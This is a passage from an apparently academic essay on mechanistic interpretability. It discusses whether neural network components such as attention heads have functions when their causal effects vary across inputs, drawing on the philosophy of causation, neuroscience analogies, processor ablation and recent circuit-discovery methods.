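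Some of Dupré's other objections are weaker for neural networks than for people. He argues that the every-context standard covertly assumes determinism, the idea that a full list of the relevant factors would determine which way the effect goes. A model with fixed weights is deterministic in this sense, since the input and the replacement completely determine the effect. He also objects that nobody could check whether an effect meets the standard. If 31 yes-or-no factors affect heart attacks, they have $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, combinations, and many of these would contain no people. With a network, a researcher can run every sentence in a dataset with and without the replacement and look for reversals directly, whereas no one can observe the same person both as a lifelong smoker and as a non-smoker.

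Dupré's objection still applies in full to sentences outside the dataset. He points out that the birth of one baby with an unusual constitution could make it false that smoking causes cancer. Similarly, one odd sentence could falsify any universal claim about a head, and people can write an unlimited number of sentences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* concludes that the two sides are arguing over how best to use the word "cause". They agree about which factors matter, and Eells himself later proposed a measure of average causal significance that uses the same two quantities as Dupré's test. Likewise, both sides would accept all ten numbers in the table. The every-context standard suits someone asking whether the head can ever hurt performance, and the average suits someone asking how removing the head would change performance on that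 dataset.

Neither standard tests whether the head has a function in Cummins's sense, which depends on what the head can do. A head that always copies the name it attends to could produce all ten effects by attending to the indirect object in seven sentences and to the subject in three.

### The same dispute about brain regions

Brain scans show that a single region is often active during many different tasks. Klein argues in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012) that scans of single regions therefore give only weak support to theories of how the mind works. If a region takes part in reading, music and planning hand movements, its activity doesn't show which of these the person is doing. Researchers have responded to this problem in three ways, each with a counterpart for attention heads.

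One response is to look for a single, more abstract function that covers all of a part's uses. The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston called for a new "cognitive ontology", a vocabulary for describing each brain region this way. Klein objects that a description abstract enough to cover every use is unlikely to reveal anything interesting about cognition. For example, "moves information between positions" is true of an attention head on every input, but it is equally true of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Some abstract descriptions are still informative. "Suppresses words that the model is about to repeat" applies across a wide range of text but is false of most heads.

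Klein prefers to attribute functions to a brain region relative to a context, so that it can do one thing during reading and another during movement. This fits polysemantic attention heads well, since they do different things on different inputs. For both regions and heads, though, it is easy to keep adding contexts, so a contextual function needs a context that people can recognise without first measuring the region's activity.

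The third response is to study the whole network a region belongs to, not just the region. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, recommends network science as a more productive framework for studying the mind than the debate over whether it consists of separate modules. Some philosophers, whom Burnston calls holists in *Getting over Atomism*, go further. They argue that complex systems are so sensitive to context, and their parts so interdependent, that we can't divide them into parts with functions, so mechanistic explanation fails too.

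This is the sceptic's argument applied to brains. Burnston replies that this kind of complexity rules out only one notion of functional decomposition, "atomism", so we can give up atomism without giving up parts. The view that only the whole network has a function also has trouble explaining why damage to different parts has different results. For example, ablating heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 impairs the choice between two names, while ablating most other heads doesn't. The natural explanation is that those heads can do something the others can't, which is a claim about parts.

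### Transistors with known operations

Brains and language models make poor test cases for the first premise, because nobody knows in advance what their parts do. Engineers do know this for the MOS 6502 processor that Jonas and Kording simulated. The table shows how removing each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, affected the three video games they tested:

| Result of removing the transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
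|---|---|---|
| None of the three games starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two of the games fail to start | 385 | 11% |
| All three games start | 1,565 | 45% |

The 385 transistors in the middle row have the kind of effect the sceptic considers disqualifying. If stopping a game counts as an effect of 1 and not stopping it as 0, their coefficients of variation across the three games are 0.71 or 1.41, depending on whether they stop two games or one. By the first premise, none of them has a function. But anyone with the circuit diagram can say what each one does, and each does the same thing in every game.

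A steady effect doesn't reveal a function either. Removing any of the 1,560 transistors in the first row has the same result in all three games, so their coefficient of variation is 0. The experiment supports only one description of them, "needed to start a game", which fits both a transistor that stores a number and one that helps to add two numbers. The last row is equally uninformative. Some of its 1,565 transistors may serve instructions that the games don't use, and others may affect something that happens after the start.

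Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation, because they could then have used the damage to find the parts that carry it out. Researchers try to do this for language models with narrow tasks such as indirect object identification. But even a short sentence requires a model to handle grammar, names and word order at once, and Jonas and Kording note that neuroscientists have the same difficulty designing behaviour that needs only one aspect of the brain.

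The processor also shows that finding a part's function requires knowing both what the part can do and how the rest of the system uses it. All of its transistors are the same physical type of switch, but one belongs to an adder and another to a register because of how the engineers connected them. By analogy, two heads that both copy the word they attend to could have different functions if different heads control where they attend.

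A sceptic could fairly reply that the processor is too favourable an example, because engineers designed its transistors to follow simple rules, and Jonas and Kording knew those rules before they removed any transistors. Nobody designed head 9.3, and it may not follow any rule much shorter than a list of its weights. The processor shows that a part can have a function without having a steady effect, but it gives no reason to think that a particular head has a function.

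### The form of the argument that survives

The general argument fails because no single reading of "contribution" makes both of its premises plausible. If a contribution is an effect on the output, the second premise is largely true, but the spare kidney and the 385 transistors are counterexamples to the first. If a contribution is a capacity to perform some operation, the first premise is reasonable, since Cummins also requires a regular link between trigger and response, but variation in effects can't establish the second.

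A narrower argument does survive:

1. To show that a component has a function, one needs evidence of a capacity that helps to explain something the model can do.
2. For many components, the only evidence is an average effect on one dataset.
3. Therefore nobody has yet shown that those components have the functions people attribute to them.

This argument is about evidence, so researchers can answer it for one component at a time by finding a rule for what the component does, testing the rule on new inputs and showing how other parts use the result. If they look hard for a rule and find none, the sceptic would be right about that component. Its weights would be the only full account of what it does, and by Cummins's own standard there would be little point in talking about its function.

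Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small passes this test for most of what it does, even though its effect changes sign. Li and colleagues found which answer head 9.3 in Gemma favours on two kinds of prompt, but that head hasn't passed the test because nobody has yet shown what it reads and writes on either kind.

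## Describing a component by a distribution over inputs

When a component's effect varies, researchers can report how it varies over a stated set of inputs instead of looking for a single role. The simplest description gives the mean effect and its spread. A mixture description divides the inputs into groups, each with its own mechanism and typical effect. A conditional rule predicts the effect on an input from properties researchers can check in advance, such as the order of the names in a sentence.

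### A mean that fits almost no input

Suppose that a head's effects centre on +1.0 on 70% of inputs and on −0.5 on the other 30%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. The mean effect is 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is close to almost none of the actual effects. The law of total variance splits the variance of the effect $E$ into a part within the groups $G$ and a part between them:

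$$\mathrm{Var}(E) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(E \mid G)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[E \mid G])$$

The variance within groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance between groups is 0.7 × (1.0 − 0.55)² + 0.3 × (−0.5 − 0.55)² = 0.4725. The total variance is 0.4825, so the standard deviation is about 0.69. Group membership accounts for 98% of the variance.

A second head could have the same mean and standard deviation, but with normally distributed effects that form no groups and that nobody can predict. Reporting only the mean and standard deviation would not distinguish the two heads.

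| | Two groups | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Effects within 0.2 of the mean | 0.4% | 23% |
| Negative effects | 30% | 21% |
| Typical error when predicting the mean every time | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Typical error when the group is known | 0.10 | – |

The last row applies only if one can identify an input's group before measuring the effect. A rule that correctly classifies 90% of the inputs in each group would account for 59% of the variance, not 98%.

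Grouping inputs by their measured effects can also account for a high percentage of the variance when the effects form no clusters. If the effects are normally distributed, splitting them at the mean accounts for 64% of the variance, and the best division into eight groups accounts for about 97%. The two groups in the example account for 98%, which two groups of normally distributed effects could not do, so those clusters are real. But they don't show that the head has two mechanisms, because one operation can help on some inputs and hurt on others.

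### Probabilities over circuits

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a circuit search should produce a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit. They treat the circuits from their bootstrap samples as a first approximation of this distribution, in which an edge that appeared in 90 of 100 circuits would have a probability of about 0.9. They propose Bayesian methods for a more formal version.

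This number measures uncertainty about an average, not variation between inputs. Suppose an edge has the two-group effects above and a search keeps every edge whose average effect exceeds 0.5. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.069, and the search keeps the edge in about 76% of datasets. With 10,000 inputs, the search keeps it almost every time, although its effect still has the opposite sign from the average on 30% of inputs.

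Méloux and colleagues also want to separate noise in the gradient approximation from true variation across inputs. They suggest that large true variation would limit how universal a mechanism can be. In the example, the edge's effect is nearly constant within each group, so true variation needs to be split further into variation between groups and variation within them. They also suggest penalising edges whose scores vary, which could discard an edge like this one.

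Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn inclusion probabilities into a guarantee:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 0.6, and run an existing circuit search on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
3. Include a component if the search selects it with a probability above 0.95, exclude it if the search omits it with a probability above 0.95, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

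If someone replaces one example in the dataset, the random deletion removes that example 60% of the time, and the search then gets the same data as before. The component's inclusion probability can therefore fall by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, so most runs would still select it. Replacing two examples could lower the probability by 0.64, so the guarantee covers only one change at these settings. (Anani and colleagues state the guarantee for the decision itself. However, a component at 0.55 would fail the 0.95 rule if one repeated the procedure on the altered dataset, so the calculation protects only the majority vote.)

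In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the indirect object task needed 13% of the edges to reach full accuracy, while the circuit found by the ordinary search needed 30%. The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every picture "digital watch" would score 100% on digital watches. On a set of difficult photographs, a full model recognised 7% and its certified circuits 94%. Accuracy this far above the full model's shows that the circuits don't reproduce what the model does.

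The guarantee covers changes to the dataset and doesn't establish that a component matters on each input. Abstaining may even remove a component that matters greatly on a few examples, because its selection depends on whether those examples are deleted. In the digital watch circuit, the method abstained mostly on neurons that respond to hands, wrists and other features that aren't specific to watches. Anani and colleagues regard such neurons as spurious, but the model may rely on some of them when a watch is on someone's wrist.

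### Different hypotheses for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the mixture version to GPT-2 small. They trained the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested what each layer represents. If a layer represents the sum of the first two numbers, patching that value from 5 + 4 + 1 into 2 + 3 + 6 should change the answer from 11 to 15. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the model had computed the total. Between those layers, each hypothesis about a single number or a partial sum predicted only some of the results.

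They concluded that a layer represents different quantities on different inputs, and assigned each input to one of several hypotheses. With the inputs divided into sets $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$, a combined hypothesis about the intermediate value $P$ might be

$$P(x,y,z) = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } (x,y,z) \in \Delta_1 \\ y+z & \text{if } (x,y,z) \in \Delta_2 \\ x+y+z & \text{if } (x,y,z) \in \Delta_3 \end{cases}$$

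The last case is trivial because it requires only that the layer contain enough information to produce the answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a hypothesis's strength by the share of inputs it assigns to the other cases. They then look for the strongest combination that reaches a chosen accuracy.

An earlier method, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), looked for the largest set of inputs on which one hypothesis held without exception. It linked two inputs if patching between them worked in both directions, then searched for the largest group in which every pair was linked.

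Pîslar and colleagues also studied a second task, evaluating true/false expressions, which had 64 possible inputs. In one comparison, each hypothesis alone covered at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination reached 88%. At a required accuracy of 80%, the single hypotheses already covered every input, so combining them could not increase coverage.

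The method is open to the objection that groups chosen after the fact can fit anything, because it assigns inputs according to how well each hypothesis did on them. It starts with the hypothesis that covers the most inputs and adds inputs that another one fits, so a combination can't cover fewer inputs than its best member. The resulting groups are lists, which don't show where a new input belongs. The paper also gives an invented example that divides sums by whether the first number is at most 3, from 4 to 6, or larger. One could test a division like that by finding it on half of the sums and checking it on the rest. The random groups in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* served as a similar check.

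Even groups defined in advance may not have separate mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* grouped inputs by how common their tokens were and found circuits that differed in structure but worked on each other's inputs. To check that this test could detect a real difference, the paper applied it to small transformers trained to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the test found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. For common and rare tokens, the test could have reliably detected an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

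### A rule with 44 numbers

The best example of a conditional rule comes from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They studied how models answer questions such as "What does Tim love?" after a list like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea." In each experiment, they replaced the activation at the last token, in the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, with the activation from a different list and question. In the second list, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. Each possible mechanism then predicts a different answer from the original list:

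- A positional mechanism looks up the second entry and gives "jam".
- A lexical mechanism looks up Ann and gives "ale".
- A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the word "pie" and gives "pie".

With 20 entries, the positional mechanism almost fully determined the answers of Gemma-2-2B for entries near either end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. There, the other two mechanisms did more of the work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score of entry $i$:

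$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position, and the other two terms each raise the score of a single entry. All three mechanisms can contribute on every input, unlike in a mixture.

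For each of the 8,000 combinations of the three positions, they ran 150 patching experiments and averaged the model's answer probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. A purely positional account scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all entries as equally likely.

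This result helps answer the objection that a distributional description is, in the limit, just a table of inputs and effects. A full table would need 8,000 × 20 = 160,000 probabilities, while the formula has 44 fitted numbers for each type of question. Part of the formula is still a table, because the lexical and reflexive weights have a separate value for each position, so a list of 40 entries would need 80 weights. The width of the bell curve needs only three numbers for a list of any length. For one type of question, the fitted weights were low at the start of the list, flat in the middle and higher at the end, so a short formula could probably replace them.

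The test used averages, so it doesn't show how well the formula predicts a single answer. The held-out combinations were new, but each position in them had almost certainly occurred in the fitting data. In a separate experiment, adding filler sentences between the entries weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise. The weights therefore depend on the length of the text, which the formula leaves out.

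A mean with its spread summarises effects without explaining how they arise, as does a mixture that only lists typical effects for each group. Each term in the formula, however, stands for a process that researchers can test separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive mechanism passes on a pointer or the answer itself by changing the answer in the second list to "cod", a word missing from the original list. Patching at the usual layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier activation therefore carried a pointer that needed a matching word in the text, which a summary of effect sizes could not have shown.

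Conditional rules can also predict when a part matters. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* splits weight matrices into pieces and gives each piece a tiny network that predicts its importance as a value $g$ between 0 and 1. The network's only input is the strength of the piece's response to the model's input. During training, the method multiplies the piece by a random number between $g$ and 1, and the model's output has to stay the same. Predicting an importance of 1 every time would always meet this requirement, so the training also penalises high values. In toy models whose mechanisms were known in advance, the method recovered those mechanisms.

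### Guarantees for every input in a domain

Instead of describing a distribution, one can choose a set of inputs and prove something about all of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in small image classifiers. They required the output of the circuit $f_C$ to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output $f_G$:

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

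The domain $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most a set amount. There are infinitely many such images, so no one can test them all. Hadad and colleagues instead joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and used verification software to prove a bound on the difference between the two outputs.

The comparison search was the same but checked the tolerance only on sampled images. The table shows how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole domain, as all of the certified circuits did.

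| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

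Most circuits that fitted the sampled images therefore failed on some nearly identical image, and adding a few more components was enough to prevent this. But the guarantee covers only the circuit as a whole. A component may belong to it only because removing that component would violate the tolerance on a single image. The same software could in principle test the direction claim for one component by comparing the intact network with a copy in which the component's output is replaced. It would either prove that the effect is positive throughout the domain or look for a counterexample. Hadad and colleagues did not try this.

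The method is hard to transfer to language models, partly because verification software can't yet handle networks of that size. Text is also discrete, so a small neighbourhood around the vector for "Mary" contains no other name. But if the task is narrow enough, a researcher can test every input. For example, a template with two different names drawn from a list of 100 gives 9,900 sentences, and a researcher could measure a head's effect on all of them. These measurements would establish the head's effect on those sentences, but not on sentences from another template.

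Some guarantees also allow explanations of single inputs to be combined. Adding components to an ordinary circuit can make it fit the network worse. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this can't happen if the circuit also has to work for every value that the components outside it could have on inputs in the domain. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly try to decompose a language model's weights so that if one set of pieces is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together are enough for both. Their decomposition has this property only approximately.

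### Choosing the inputs

Any description by distribution depends on which inputs researchers sample. The mean in the two-group example changes with the mixture of inputs, as the average does in Dupré's test. It is 0.55 if 70% of the inputs belong to the first group and 0 if a third do, while the groups' typical effects stay at +1.0 and −0.5. A conditional rule depends much less on the sample if its condition captures what makes the effect change, but it may still fail on kinds of input missing from the sample.

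The right distribution depends on the question. Predicting the effect of removing a head from a deployed model requires the text its users send, while explaining why training produced the head requires the training text. A set of 15 templates represents neither, because its proportions reflect which sentences the researchers happened to write.

The replacements need a distribution too. If researchers use several counterfactuals per input, they can apply the law of total variance again, treating each input as a group. The variance within groups comes from the choice of counterfactual, and the variance between groups comes from the inputs.

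### When a condition is part of the operation

Suppose the head in the two-group example suppresses repeated names, much as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does, and the repeated name is the wrong answer in the first group and the right answer in the second. "Lowers the logit of the repeated name" is then a better description of the head's effect than the conditional rule "+1.0 when the repeated name is wrong and −0.5 when it is right." The rule is accurate, but the first description covers both groups with one statement and also predicts which logit will change. The difference in size between the two effects still needs an explanation.

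When the condition in a conditional rule concerns what the component reads, the rule describes a single fixed operation. For example, many neurons output their input $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The short rule $\max(0, x)$ covers both cases.

If the condition concerns what later layers do, the component may also perform a fixed operation, but the rule describes the network around it. Researchers can test this by saving the component's output on an input from one group and inserting it into the run on a matched input from the other group. If the same output now has the opposite effect, measured against the same replacement value, the later layers cause the reversal.

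In other cases, the conditional rule may be the best description available because no shorter one exists. It is unclear whether this is true of the formula Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted. Its three terms could be separate processes, or they could come from one attention operation that compares position, word and pointer at once and favours whichever matches most clearly. If they come from one operation, the clarity of each match should predict the weights, including for lists longer than those used to fit them.
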